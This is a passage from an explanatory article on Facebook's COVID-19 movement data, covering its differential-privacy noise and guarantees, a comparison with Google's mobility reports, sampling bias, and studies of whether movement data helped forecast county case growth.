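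Facebook set the scale in proportion to the most that one person could change the result, a quantity called the sensitivity. Removing one person from the county could lower the total number of tiles by up to 200, because of the cap, and could lower the Stay Put count by at most 1. Dividing each sensitivity by epsilon gives the scale:

$$b_{\text{tiles}} = \frac{200}{\epsilon}, \qquad b_{\text{Stay Put}} = \frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

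Facebook used an epsilon of 1 for each measure, so the noise scales were 200 and 1. It added the noise to the county's total, then divided by the number of users. If the random draws in the example are +150 tiles for the total and −1.2 people for the Stay Put count, the published average becomes 18,150 / 2,000 = 9.075 tiles, and Change in Movement becomes −39.5% instead of −40%. Stay Put becomes 34.94% instead of 35%. The baseline is also noisy, since Facebook calculated it from noisy February averages.

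The 200-tile cap mainly limits the noise. If Facebook had counted up to 900 tiles for a long-distance driver, it would have needed 4.5 times as much noise in every county to hide that person. At Philadelphia's latitude, a straight drive of about 60 miles crosses 200 tiles, although a tile counts only if the phone reports its location there.

### What epsilon promises

Differential privacy limits how much the published result can depend on any one person. In the version that applies here, take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's data for a single day. A method $A$ satisfies epsilon-differential privacy if, for every set of possible results $S$,

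$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[A(D') \in S],$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. With an epsilon of 1, no result can be more than $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely with the person as without.

Laplace noise achieves this because its probability density falls by a fixed factor for each step away from the center. Removing someone who visited 200 tiles shifts the whole curve by 200, which changes the density at any point by at most a factor of

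$$e^{200/b} = e^{200\epsilon/200} = e^{\epsilon}.$$

Differential privacy promises that the published result will be about the same whether or not you contribute your data, as Near and Darais (2023) explain in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). People can still learn about you from the behavior of others. If the file shows that 80% of a county's users stayed home on a Sunday, your boss may guess that you did too, but could have made the same guess if your phone had been off. The promise covers only what Facebook published, not the original location records, which the company still held and a data breach could have exposed.

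Epsilon also limits how sure an attacker can become. Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022), in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*, consider an attacker who starts with a 50% belief that a person is in the data. After seeing the result, the attacker's belief can be at most

$$\frac{e^{\epsilon}}{1+e^{\epsilon}}.$$

That limit is 73% for an epsilon of 1. Each person contributes to both measures, so Facebook added the two epsilons to get a total of 2 per day, which raises the limit to 88%.

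Adding the two privacy losses is cautious, since nobody can visit 200 tiles and stay in a single tile on the same day. If the scale of the tile noise is always 200, a person who stays in one tile changes the Stay Put count by 1 and the tile total by 1, for a combined loss of 1 + 1/200, or about 1. Someone who visits 15 tiles has a loss of 15/200 = 0.075. The protection is therefore weakest for people who visit very many tiles and people who stay in one.

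Damien Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* gives other epsilons that also cover one person's data for one day. Google used 1.68 for its data on symptom searches, and Apple uses between 2 and 16 for various phone features. Facebook's epsilon of 2 was toward the strict end of this range. Its disclosure was also better than usual. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that companies use a wider range of epsilons than academic researchers do and often disclose too little about them.

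### The noise in large and small counties

Facebook added the same amount of noise to every county's total, so the average is less noisy in counties with more people in the data. The standard deviation of the noise in the average is $200\sqrt{2}/|U|$, or about $283/|U|$, tiles per person for Change in Movement, and $\sqrt{2}/|U|$ for Stay Put, where $|U|$ is the number of people. The table gives the results at the full cap of 200 tiles, before and after averaging over seven days, which divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$.

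| Qualifying users | Average tiles, one day | Average tiles, weekly mean | Stay Put, one day | Stay Put, weekly mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.47 points | 0.18 points |
| 2,000 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.07 points | 0.03 points |
| 20,000 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.007 points | 0.003 points |

For a county with 20,000 users, the noise is too small to matter. But for a county with 300 users and a baseline of 15 tiles, noise of 0.94 tiles per person shifts Change in Movement by about 6 percentage points. On one day in twenty, the noise exceeds 2 tiles per person, or 13 points. A forecaster who looked at single days could easily mistake the noise for a change in behavior.

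Weekly averages are much less noisy, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The forecasts were weekly, so most modelers already averaged over the week. Averaging over time doesn't reduce noise in the baseline as much, because every later week uses the same February figures. In the 300-user county, baseline noise shifts the whole series up or down by about one point, which matters little to a model that uses changes in movement within a county.

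Noise of 2.4 points can still weaken a model. In a simple linear regression, random error in an input makes its estimated effect too small. If the county's true weekly movement varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimate shrinks to

$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 2.4^2} \approx 0.81$$

of its true size, a loss of about 19%. Forecasters could not easily correct for this because the public file had no column for the number of users behind each figure. They could give less weight to counties with small populations, but that is only a rough substitute.

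For Stay Put in rural counties, the small number of users is a bigger problem than the privacy noise. If 30% of all residents stay put, a random sample of 300 would give a share with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/300}$, or 2.6 percentage points, more than five times the noise that Facebook added. Averaging over a week reduces this sampling error less than it reduces the noise, because mostly the same 300 people appear every day.

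### Gaps in the guarantee

Facebook's public statements claimed stronger privacy protection than the mathematics supported. In *Privacy Matters*, McGorman, who worked on Data for Good, wrote that the framework ensured "no one can identify specific people in these datasets." Differential privacy provides a more limited guarantee, which the published method does not fully meet.

The first problem is that Facebook added noise to the tile total and the Stay Put count but divided both by the exact number of users, which it also used to decide which counties to omit. Suppose exactly 300 people qualify in a county. If one of them turns off Location History, the county disappears from the file. An attacker who already knew that the other 299 were in the data would learn for certain whether the last person was. Differential privacy with any finite epsilon rules out such certainty. Desfontaines also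 notes that the 300-person cutoff does not appear to be differentially private. Facebook could easily have fixed this by adding noise to the number of users and accepting a slightly larger epsilon.

There may be a more serious problem with the scale of the noise. Herdağdelen and colleagues define the sensitivity as the most tiles visited by any individual, which they cap at 200 "but which can be smaller." If Facebook took this number from each day's data, one person could change the scale of the noise. In a county where one person visited 150 tiles and nobody else visited more than 80, the scale would be 150 with that person in the data and 80 without them. The chance that the published total was more than 800 tiles from the true total for everyone else would be about 1 in 130 with the person and 1 in 22,000 without. The first chance is more than 160 times the second, but an epsilon of 1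 allows a ratio of only 2.7. Using a scale of 200 everywhere would have avoided this. The definition doesn't make clear whether Facebook did so, so the noise figures in the table are upper limits for what it added.

*A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024) distinguishes privacy guarantees that cover a single visit, a person's whole day, or everything the person contributes. Facebook's epsilon of 2 covers one day. Facebook needed only one snapshot for the Social Connectedness Index, but it needed new data every day for the movement file, and the daily epsilons add up. After a week the total is 14, which puts the limit on an attacker's certainty above 99.9999%, effectively no limit. The total reaches 730 after a year, and Facebook went on releasing movement data well beyond that, later through a successor dataset called Movement Distribution.

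Privacy losses add up over time. For example, a person who never leaves home raises the Stay Put count by 1 every day. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, so a single day's count reveals little about them. Averaged over 100 days, however, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14. An attacker who knew the correct count for everyone else could subtract it from each day's noisy count, average the results and see a difference of 1, seven times the standard deviation of the averaged noise.

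The attacker would need to know, for each of the 100 days, which of the county's other users stayed in one tile. In practice nobody has that information, and anyone who did would have little reason to study the public file.

Researchers disagreed about how much weight to give this imaginary attacker in a dispute over other mobility data from Google. Bassolas and colleagues had used weekly counts of trips between pairs of small areas, with an epsilon of 0.66, and stated that an attacker could improve on a random guess by at most 16 percentage points. Houssiau and colleagues objected that this limit holds only for someone who makes a single trip. One of them had made 32 different trips in a typical week, which would make the attacker 95.4% certain that he was in the data. Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to: On the difficulty of achieving differential privacy in practice*,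 agreed that they should have stated more clearly that the guarantee covered one trip between two places in one week. But they called an attacker with perfect knowledge of everyone else unrealistic, and Houssiau and colleagues had themselves written that such an attacker was probably unrealistic for data shared with trusted researchers.

Facebook's averages over at least 300 people reveal very little about any one of them to an ordinary reader, so the practical risk was probably low. But most of that protection came from the averaging. The formal guarantee, which was supposed to hold against any attacker, was much weaker over a year than an epsilon of 2 suggests. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024), in *Anonymization*, recommend combining such guarantees with tests in which researchers try to attack the data. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not report such a test.

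### Google's Community Mobility Reports

Google published comparable data from April 2, 2020, also based on people who had opted in to its Location History setting. Its reports covered visits to categories of places such as shops, parks and transit stations, time spent at home, and how many people went to work. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that avoids some of the problems in Facebook's.

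| | Facebook | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Mean for the weekday, February 2–29 | Median for the weekday, January 3 to February 6 |
| Noise in a county's count of people (standard deviation) | 1.4 for Stay Put | 6.4 for workers or visitors |
| Minimum number of users | 300, exact count | 100, after adding noise |
| Unreliable figures | Published | Withheld |
| Epsilon per person per day | 2 | Up to 2.64 |

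Google's larger epsilon covers more statistics, so it does not by itself mean weaker protection. Each person could contribute to up to four combinations of place and category, plus the home and work figures, and Google published all of these for countries, states and counties. Only half of the epsilon of 2.64 went to county figures. For a single county count, Google added about four and a half times as much noise as Facebook did.

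Google also added noise to the number of users before dividing by it or checking it against the minimum of 100. Like Facebook's, though, its privacy guarantee covers only one day at a time. Because the baseline was a median, one unusual day, such as Martin Luther King Jr. Day on January 20, had little effect on it, so nobody had to pick out holidays by hand.

The difference between Google's and Facebook's data mattered most to forecasters in small counties. Google withheld any percentage change if noise had at least a 5% chance of throwing it off by more than 10 points. By that standard, Facebook would have had to withhold Change in Movement for the 300-user county with a baseline of 15 tiles per user. At Google's confidence level, the noise at the full cap is up to 738 tiles in either direction, or about 16 points. A county would need roughly 500 users to bring the daily noise alone below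 10 points. Stay Put would easily meet the standard, since the same calculation gives 1.2 points.

A forecaster therefore had a choice between gaps in Google's data and noise in Facebook's. Noise is usually easier to handle in a weekly model because some of it averages out, whereas the modeler has to guess a missing value or drop the county. But with gaps, the forecaster at least knew which counties had a problem.

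### Epidemic models with noisy travel data

Several researchers have tested how much privacy noise changes the results of epidemic models, but using travel between places rather than Stay Put or Change in Movement. In *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (2023; journal version 2024), Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock used 305 days of phone records from about 7 million people in Afghanistan. They counted daily trips between each pair of regions, added Laplace noise and set counts below 15 to zero.

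Kohli and colleagues then simulated epidemics that began with 1% of people in one region infected. In the simulations, officials imposed restrictions in a region once the modeled share of people infected there exceeded 20%. The team checked how often the noisy data led to the same daily decision as the original data.

| Epsilon per trip | Same decision, provinces | Same decision, districts |
|---|---|---|
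| 0.1 | 90–98% | 64–83% |
| 0.5 | 96–99% | 72–91% |
| 1.0 | 97–99% | 77–91% |

The size of the areas mattered more than epsilon. Districts are smaller than provinces, so many pairs of districts have only a few trips between them, and the noise and the cutoff distort small counts the most. Precision and recall were also lower for epidemics that started in Hirat, which had 3,733 outgoing trips on an average day, than for those that started in Kabul, which had 18,602. Stay Put and Change in Movement avoid part of this problem because they need only one number per county instead of one for every pair of counties.

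Kohli and colleagues also tracked privacy loss over the 305 days. With an epsilon of 0.5 per trip, the average person's loss was 7 for provinces and 26 for districts. They calculate that the loss from Google's reports would total 805.2 over the same period. The figures are not quite comparable, because Google's is the most that anyone could lose, while the other two are averages for real people. Those averages are low partly because people in the phone records made few trips between regions.

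They then attacked the data, using a machine learning model to predict whether a given person was in the unprotected trip counts. The model scored 0.62 to 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding noise lowered the score by 3% at most, and in some cases not at all. This supports the view that averages and counts over many people carry little practical risk even without noise. It also means the noise added little protection against this attack.

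In the preprint *A standardised differential privacy framework for epidemiological modelling with mobile phone data*, Savi, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used data on travel between the 62 counties of New York State from August to November 2020. The data came from phone apps that show advertising and covered 3 to 7% of the population. The researchers added increasing amounts of noise to the data and fed the results into a compartmental model that moves people between counties. Their eight scenarios varied the counties where the outbreak started, how well connected those counties were and how easily the disease spread. They ran each combination 1,000 times.

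Most of the ten results that Savi and colleagues tracked, including the size of the epidemic and the timing of its peak, stayed close to their original values up to a noise scale of 20, which corresponds to an epsilon of 0.05 per release. With more noise, the model predicted epidemics that were too small overall but spread too fast. The noise weakened the simulated connections to large population centers and created trips between places that had few or none, so the disease reached more small counties, where it infected fewer people. Savi and colleagues warn that noise may harm predictions for rural areas more than those for places connected to cities.

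This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about forecasts. Savi and colleagues compared noisy data with data that already contained noise, because the company that supplied the data had added some before sharing it. They note in the journal version that the company did not disclose how much. They also compared simulations with other simulations, never with reported cases. A model's output can stay the same under heavy noise because the model averages the noise out or because the travel data had little influence on the output.

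### Who was missing

Modelers can account for privacy noise because its size is known, but people missing from the data are much harder to account for. Only people who had a Facebook account, the right location settings and a phone that reported its position for much of the day were counted. *Mobile phone tracking*, an earlier study of exposure to air pollution, warns that children, older people and poor people are less likely to have a phone, and that statistical methods cannot easily correct for this because the gaps are not random. Older people who were online were also less likely to use Facebook, so the movement data underrepresented them, as the friendship data did.

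Rural people were also missing because the file left out counties with fewer than 300 qualifying residents. At a hypothetical qualifying rate of 5%, a county would have needed 6,000 people to appear in the file. At 3%, it would have needed 10,000, more than any county in the smallest fifth has. A small drop in how many people share their location can therefore remove many rural counties from the data.

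A sample like this can still be useful for forecasting. If older residents always move about half as much as Facebook users, a model can learn how the users' movement relates to cases without data on the others. Problems arise when the groups change their behavior at different times. In early summer, young adults might go back to bars while older residents stay home. The county's average in the Facebook data would then rise faster than movement in the population as a whole, and a model fitted to data from April would predict too many cases.

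The sample also changed from day to day. Change in Movement compares the people in a county on a given day with the people who were there in February, and they may not be the same people. When a university closed in March, students who went home to their parents began counting toward their parents' county. In the college town, the average now described mostly permanent residents, but the baseline still included the students. Change in Movement could rise or fall there even if every remaining resident kept the same routine. Wealthy New Yorkers who moved to their second homes had a similar effect on the counties they went to.

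Separate figures for age or income groups would have helped, but they would have been noisier with the same privacy protection. If Facebook had divided a county's 2,000 users into five equal groups, each group's average would have had five times as much noise as the county's. *Addressing the socioeconomic divide in computational modeling for infectious diseases* calls for differential privacy in every release of behavioral data from phones. Under that requirement, modelers who want to study poorer groups separately would have to accept noisier figures, larger areas or a weaker privacy guarantee.

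### What tiles could not show

Even a perfect sample would have measured movement, not the contact through which the virus spreads. A person hiking alone through a forest may cross ten tiles without meeting anyone. Someone who lives in a large apartment building can go to a crowded party downstairs and still count as staying put. Tile counts don't record whether people were indoors, how close together they stood, how long they stayed or whether they wore masks.

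The relationship between tiles and contact also differs between places. A Manhattan resident's home, office, gym and favorite restaurant might all be within two or three tiles, while a single drive to the grocery store in rural Nebraska can cross dozens. Change in Movement removes the difference in average tile counts by comparing each county with its own February, but a 20% drop may still mean many fewer contacts in one county and almost no change in another. The formula also counts tiles the same way wherever they are, so a day of errands in town and a trip to a city with a large outbreak can give the same number, even though the trip is much more likely to bring the virus home.

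A model can learn such differences between counties from past data if they stay the same. But masks and distancing changed the relationship between movement and infection during 2020. A person who visited the same 15 tiles on a day in February and a day in October would look identical in the Facebook data on both days, even if they wore a mask and ate outdoors in October.

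## 2020 and 2021: whether changes in movement predicted later cases

In spring 2020, people in the hardest-hit US counties cut their travel by about half, and case growth slowed a week or two later. That made movement data look promising as an early warning. Evaluating the data involves three separate questions: whether movement correlates with later case growth, whether it causes that growth, and whether movement data improve a forecast that already uses recent cases.

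A correlation between movement and later cases doesn't show that movement caused infections or that it would improve a forecast. If people start wearing masks in the same week that they stop commuting, movement will correlate with later cases even if only the masks reduced infections. Movement can also cause infections but add little to a forecast, if recent case counts already reflect its effect. And it can improve a forecast without affecting infections, for example if people stay home because they hear about an outbreak at a local factory before the official count includes it.

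### The strong correlation of spring 2020

Badr, Du and colleagues (2020) published the best-known early result in *Association between mobility patterns and COVID-19 transmission in the USA*. They studied the 25 counties with the most cases in mid-April, leaving out King County, Washington, because its outbreak had started earlier. They used phone data to count each day's trips to, from and within each county, then divided that count by the normal number for that weekday in January. By April 17 this mobility ratio ranged from 0.35 in New York City to 0.63 in Harris County, Texas.

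They measured the growth in cases with a ratio of logarithms:

$$\text{GR} = \frac{\log(\text{average daily new cases over the last 3 days})}{\log(\text{average daily new cases over the last 7 days})}.$$

A value above 1 means that daily cases are rising. The growth ratio matched the mobility ratio best with a lag of 11 days, which is about the time an infection takes to appear in the case count. At that lag the correlation was above 0.7 in 20 of the 25 counties, from 0.53 in Harris County to 0.90 in Essex County, New Jersey. A single model for all 25 had a correlation of 0.71 and gave

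$$\text{GR}_t = 0.88 + 0.24 \times \text{MR}_{t-11}.$$

The predicted growth ratio is 1.12 with normal travel and 1.00 with half the normal number of trips, at which point cases stop growing. If a county has averaged 100 new cases a day over the past week, a ratio of 1.12 means about 174 a day over the last three days; if it has averaged 1,000, the same ratio means about 2,290. Because a given ratio means faster growth in a larger outbreak, the slope of 0.24 is hard to apply elsewhere.

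The lag is also less certain than it looks, because the correlation stayed above 0.7 for lags of up to 20 days. Both series fell through March and leveled off in April, and two series with that shape will correlate at many lags. Anything else that changed in March and stayed changed, such as handwashing or school closures, would show a similar correlation. Badr and colleagues acknowledge that they could not account for masks and handwashing.

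Studies of more counties found a less uniform pattern. *Association Between Population Mobility Reductions and New COVID-19 Diagnoses* (Li, Rudolph and Mennis, 2020) also used an 11-day lag and found that fewer visits to places outside the home were associated with slower growth in new cases in most counties. *County-level mobility and sociopolitical context in the spread of COVID-19* (2025) used a 14-day lag and a statistical model with a separate term for each date, which accounts for changes common to the whole country. It found that more movement was associated with faster case growth in 66.8% of counties. Among counties where the relationship was statistically significant, the share was 69.2%, and in the remaining counties more movement was associated with slower growth. Much of the strong correlation in spring 2020 seems to have come from the whole country changing its behavior at once.

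### After April 2020

Two members of the original team qualified their result in a letter published online in November 2020, *Limitations of using mobile phone data to model COVID-19 transmission* (Badr and Gardner, 2020). They extended the analysis to all affected counties and to September 16. They again found a strong association in March and April, but it was absent afterward. They also grouped counties by outbreak size and by whether growth was speeding up, slowing down or steady, and found no consistent relationship in any group. They warned that models relying on movement data alone would probably forecast badly.

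A single average across the country could hide relationships that differ from place to place, and Jewell, Futoma and colleagues (2021), in *It’s complicated*, designed their model to find them. The team, at Apple, used a year of data on 2,951 counties up to February 2021. They first estimated when infections had occurred from the reported cases, then modeled the weekly growth rate

$$y_t = \log\left(\frac{r_t}{r_{t-1}}\right),$$

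where $r_t$ is the estimated number of new infections in week $t$. The inputs were movement, temperature, mask use and population. For movement they combined Google's six categories into one number, because similar categories can produce nonsense if they enter a model separately. In one area, a model with several categories implied that more visits to shops went with slower growth in infections.

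Jewell and colleagues used a model in which the effect of movement could differ between metropolitan areas and between four 13-week periods. The table compares the share of variation in growth rates that this model explained (its R-squared) with the share explained by a model in which movement had the same effect everywhere and at all times.

| Region | One fixed effect of movement | Effect varies by area and period |
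|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 16% | 26% |
| Northeast | 19% | 40% |
| Midwest | 20% | 36% |
| West | 18% | 25% |
| South | 12% | 15% |

These figures describe the whole model, including temperature and masks, so movement alone explains less. The fit was best in April and May 2020 and in counties with more than 250,000 people. It was poor in counties with fewer than 25,000, which make up 46% of all counties. In the most populous areas, the association between movement and infections faded over the summer and fall, returned briefly around the end of the year and then weakened again.

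The timing of the association also differed between places. It was strong in New York early in the pandemic and absent there in the fall, but around Green Bay, Wisconsin, it was strong from the summer onward. In a model that held each area's effect constant over time, the two places looked almost the same.

An unstable relationship is worse for a forecaster than one that is weak but stable. Jewell and colleagues could estimate the effect for fall 2020 because they had data for the whole fall. Someone forecasting in September had only the spring and summer to learn from, and in New York would have inferred a strong effect from those months just as it disappeared. The 26% is therefore an optimistic guide to what a forecaster could have achieved. Jewell and colleagues conclude that movement was not a reliable leading indicator.

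### Why the relationship weakened

The number of new infections depends on how many contacts people have, how risky each contact is and how many people are still susceptible. As a rough approximation, transmission is proportional to the product of the three. Suppose that between April and October a county's residents have 20% more contacts, masks make each contact 25% less risky, and 10% of residents have become immune. Transmission is then

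$$1.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

times its April level. It has fallen by 19% although people are going out more. A model that sees only movement would have predicted a rise.

Masks are the most obvious candidate, but the US data are not enough to determine how much they mattered. Jewell and colleagues estimate that a rise of 10 percentage points in mask use went with a 2% lower growth rate. But they had no surveys of mask use for the spring, so they assumed that nobody wore a mask before April 11, a week after the CDC began recommending masks, and that mask use from then until June was the same as in June. Because this variable jumps once, in April, its estimated effect could include the effects of anything else that changed that month, including the drop in travel.

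Immunity must have weakened the link between movement and later cases somewhat, since people who were already protected could move around without being infected. A much later analysis, *Evaluating the effects of population mobility on transmission during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Trauer, Shipman and colleagues, 2026), did account for immunity. It modeled epidemics in 122 countries, in most cases until 5% of the population had been vaccinated. The model tracks new variants and immunity from past infection. It also has a correction factor that changes weekly to account for whatever the rest of the model leaves unexplained. If movement explains changes in transmission, the correction factor should vary less when movement is included.

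In most countries of North America and Western Europe, it varied markedly less with Google's data and with each of the two Facebook measures. The model did best with Stay Put in 34 countries, with Google's data in 31, with Change in Movement in 10, and without movement data in the other 47. For the US, the results with Stay Put suggested that transmission changed with roughly the square of the movement measure, so a 20% drop in the measure would correspond to a 36% drop in transmission. Trauer and colleagues point out that this is plausible because an infected person and the person they might infect can both reduce their movement.

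This result supports the use of movement data more strongly than the county studies do, but it covers whole countries, where local differences like those between New York and Green Bay average out. Even at the national level, the Google data tracked transmission in the US only during parts of the period. Trauer and colleagues also fitted their model to the complete record of cases and deaths, so their result describes past transmission and does not test forecasts.

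The effects of season are even harder to separate from those of movement. People travel more in summer but also spend more time outdoors, so movement can rise while the risk per contact falls. Jewell and colleagues had only one year of data, so they could not estimate a seasonal pattern. When they let the effect of temperature change over time, it absorbed much of the signal from movement and the model overfitted.

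People also stay home because cases are rising. In *Community movement and COVID-19*, Sulyok and Walker (2020) noted negative correlations between Google's movement data and case numbers across countries. This makes sense if people and governments react to outbreaks, whereas one would expect positive correlations if movement simply drove cases. In the US, Badr and colleagues found that trips began to fall days or weeks before stay-at-home orders, so people were probably responding to the news.

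When high case counts lead people to move less, fewer cases follow, which obscures the correlation between movement and later cases. This reaction also makes movement data partly redundant with recent case counts. Jewell and colleagues could not use their model to measure how common such reactions were, because they considered any negative effect of movement physically implausible and set it to zero.

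Part of the weakening may simply reflect how little movement changed after the spring. A correlation of 0.71 means that movement accounts for about half of the variation in growth and other factors for the other half. If movement then varies only a quarter as much, while its effect per trip and all the other factors stay the same, the correlation falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1/4)^2}{(1/4)^2 + 1}} \approx 0.24.$$

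So the correlation could have collapsed even if each trip was as dangerous as before. This fits Jewell and colleagues' finding that movement was most informative when it was extremely low during the first wave, but it does not explain why the association in Green Bay became strong only after movement had begun to recover. Whether the effect or the variation shrank, the movement data became less useful for forecasting.

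### The holiday advertisement trial

A randomized trial before Thanksgiving and Christmas 2020 came closer to showing whether changing people's movement would change infections, something correlations cannot do. It used both Facebook measures as outcomes. For *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (2021), Breza, Stanford and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements in which doctors and nurses urged people to stay home for the holiday. The 20-second videos reached about 12 million users before Thanksgiving and 23 million before Christmas.

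The trial covered 820 counties in 13 states at Thanksgiving. At Christmas it covered 767, partly because the team dropped 60 rural, heavily Republican counties for fear of a backlash. The team randomized in two stages because public movement data were available only for counties, while case counts were available for individual zip codes. They first assigned half the counties to a high-intensity campaign and half to a low-intensity one, then showed the advertisements in a random 75% of zip codes in high-intensity counties and 25% in low-intensity counties. About 120 of the Thanksgiving counties had no movement data, mostly because they fell below Facebook's minimum of 300 users.

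In the three days before each holiday, Change in Movement was 0.99 percentage points lower in high-intensity counties than in low-intensity ones (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.62). Stay Put showed no effect. On the holidays, about 72% of people in both groups left home, with an estimated difference of 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.42).

Breza and colleagues compared reported cases in zip codes with and without the advertisements over the two weeks that began five days after each holiday. Cases were 3.5% lower where the advertisements had run (interval 0.7% to 6.2%). The estimated reduction was 4.2% for Christmas and 2.7% for Thanksgiving, though the Thanksgiving estimate was not statistically significant on its own. The two groups of zip codes had not differed significantly before the campaigns.

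The advertisements ran in randomly chosen places, so existing mask habits, the season and reactions to local cases can't easily explain these differences. The trial is good evidence that the campaign reduced both travel and infections. It is weaker evidence that the drop in travel caused the drop in infections, because the videos could have changed other behavior too. The Thanksgiving script told people who did visit family to wear a mask at all times. Some viewers may have traveled as planned but kept their masks on, or invited fewer guests.

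The sizes of the two effects also suggest that distance traveled was not the whole story. High- and low-intensity counties differed by 50 percentage points in the share of zip codes that got the advertisements. If the effect on travel grows in proportion to that share, full coverage would reduce movement by about

$$\frac{0.99}{0.50} \approx 2 \text{ points}.$$

A 2-point drop over three days seems small to have caused a 3.5% drop in cases over two weeks. The canceled trips may have been unusually risky, since they would have brought households together for a long indoor meal. Other precautions may also have accounted for much of the drop in cases, or the true effect on cases may lie near the bottom of its interval. Users watched at least three seconds of a video only about one in eight times it appeared, and at least 15 seconds fewer than one in fifty times.

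Even if reduced travel caused the whole drop in infections, a forecaster could hardly have used the change in travel. Breza and colleagues detected a one-point difference by averaging over hundreds of counties. In a single county near the 300-user minimum, privacy noise alone could shift a weekly average of Change in Movement by more than that. The change in behavior did not show up in Stay Put at all.

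### Early forecasts with movement data

Some researchers went straight to forecasting cases, using movement data from sources other than Facebook. Their forecasts were often reasonable, but this does not show that the movement data improved them.

*The forecast of COVID-19 spread risk at the county level* (Hssayeni, Chala and colleagues, 2021) describes an LSTM trained on daily mobility data, past COVID-19 figures and demographic information to predict each county's total cases over the next two weeks. From August 2020 to January 2021, the correlation between predicted and actual totals averaged 0.83, and the mean absolute error was 605 cases. Cases rose and fell slowly over those months, so a forecast that repeated the previous two weeks' total would probably also have correlated strongly with the actual totals. The abstract gives no error for such a baseline or for a version of the network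 without movement data, so the 0.83 correlation doesn't show whether movement data improved the forecasts.

In *Spatial-Temporal Relationship Between Population Mobility and COVID-19 Outbreaks in South Carolina*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured daily movement by counting Twitter users whose location-tagged posts showed that they had traveled more than half a mile. They added this count to a time-series model of daily cases for the state and for its five counties with the most cases. More movement was associated with more cases in all six models. They then forecast cases for the two weeks from October 29 to November 11, 2020, and calculated accuracy from the average percentage error, with 100% meaning a perfect forecast.

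| Area | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 98.7% | 90.9% | 81.6% |
| Charleston | 85.1% | 76.7% | 72.1% |
| Greenville | 93.3% | 85.2% | 74.5% |
| Horry | 69.0% | 85.9% | 72.6% |
| Spartanburg | 76.0% | 68.3% | 60.3% |
| Richland | 72.2% | 76.8% | 73.6% |

Zeng and colleagues call these results acceptable, but they report neither a version without the Twitter data nor a persistence baseline. The test covered only one two-week period. In Horry County the seven-day forecast was much more accurate than the three-day one, which suggests that much of the accuracy was due to chance. The movement data were also sparse, with fewer than 200 Twitter users a day counted as moving in each of the five counties after mid-March. This count also rises when more people tweet, even if nobody travels more.

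Tang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Interplay of Demographic Variables and Social Distancing Scores in Deep Prediction*, got closer to isolating movement's predictive value because they left past cases out of the inputs. They used three scores from the location-data company Unacast: the change in distance traveled, the change in visits to nonessential places, and the rate at which phones came near each other. An LSTM used these scores to predict how fast a county's cumulative cases would grow over the next four days. The team trained it on 501 counties and tested it on 126 others, with both sets covering February to July 2020, so the test did not measure how well the network could forecast a period outside its training data.

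The baseline was a constant forecast equal to each test county's own average growth. In the median test county, the LSTM's squared error was 62% lower than the baseline's. A linear model with the same three scores did slightly worse than the baseline, and so did a neural network without memory. Tang and colleagues conclude that the LSTM had captured a nonlinear effect of social distancing.

A simpler possible explanation is that the LSTM learned how growth in cumulative cases usually starts fast and then slows. Each county's data began on the day it reached 12 cases, and an LSTM can in principle keep track of how many days it has processed, so it could learn this pattern even if the movement scores are useless. The other two models had no memory and could not do that. The four-day lead also makes a large effect of movement unlikely. Tang and colleagues justify this lead by the incubation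 period, but that leaves out testing and reporting delays, and Badr and colleagues found the best match at 11 days.

Running the same LSTM without any movement data would have helped distinguish between the two explanations. Tang and colleagues instead removed one score at a time and saw no distinct drop in accuracy. That result fits either explanation, because the remaining two scores may have made up for the missing one.

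## 2021: a gradient-boosted model compares Facebook data with phone-location data

In November 2021, Vahedi and colleagues published a clean comparison in *Nature Communications* between a model with movement data and the same model without it, which the early forecasts had lacked. They trained a baseline model on past cases, temperature and demographics, then retrained it once with Facebook data added and once with data from SafeGraph, a company that collects phone locations from apps.

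### The target and the algorithm

The models predicted a logarithm instead of a case count:

$$y = \ln(\text{new cases per 10,000 residents} + 1).$$

A county of 40,000 people with 80 new cases has a rate of 20, so $y = \ln 21 \approx 3.04$. If the model predicts 3.20 for the coming week, the forecast is

$$(e^{3.20} - 1) \times \frac{40{,}000}{10{,}000} \approx 94 \text{ cases}.$$

A few big cities would have dominated the training if the model had learned from raw counts. They still dominate the results because Vahedi and colleagues scored the final forecasts mainly by mean absolute error (MAE) in cases.

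They tried five algorithms. XGBoost, a version of gradient-boosted trees that penalizes complicated trees, had the lowest average error on new data, at 0.319 on the log scale. An error of that size means the forecast is about 38% too high or about 27% too low. Another boosting method scored 0.329, a random forest 0.333 and a simple neural network 0.366.

The LSTM did far worse, with an error of 1.304, or a miss by a factor of almost four. Vahedi and colleagues suggest that 43 weeks of data was too little for a neural network. But the LSTM's error was 1.024 even on its training data. A network with too little data usually fits its training data well and then predicts new data poorly, so a problem with the setup or training seems more likely.

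Vahedi and colleagues chose XGBoost using the same 14 forecast dates on which they later evaluated it. This makes the final results look better than they should, but the other tree methods performed so similarly that the effect is probably small.

### One county's input row

For each county and forecast date, the model received one row of numbers. The table shows most of the row for an invented county on October 25, 2020.

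| Input | Week to Oct 24 | Week to Oct 17 | Week to Oct 10 | Week to Oct 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
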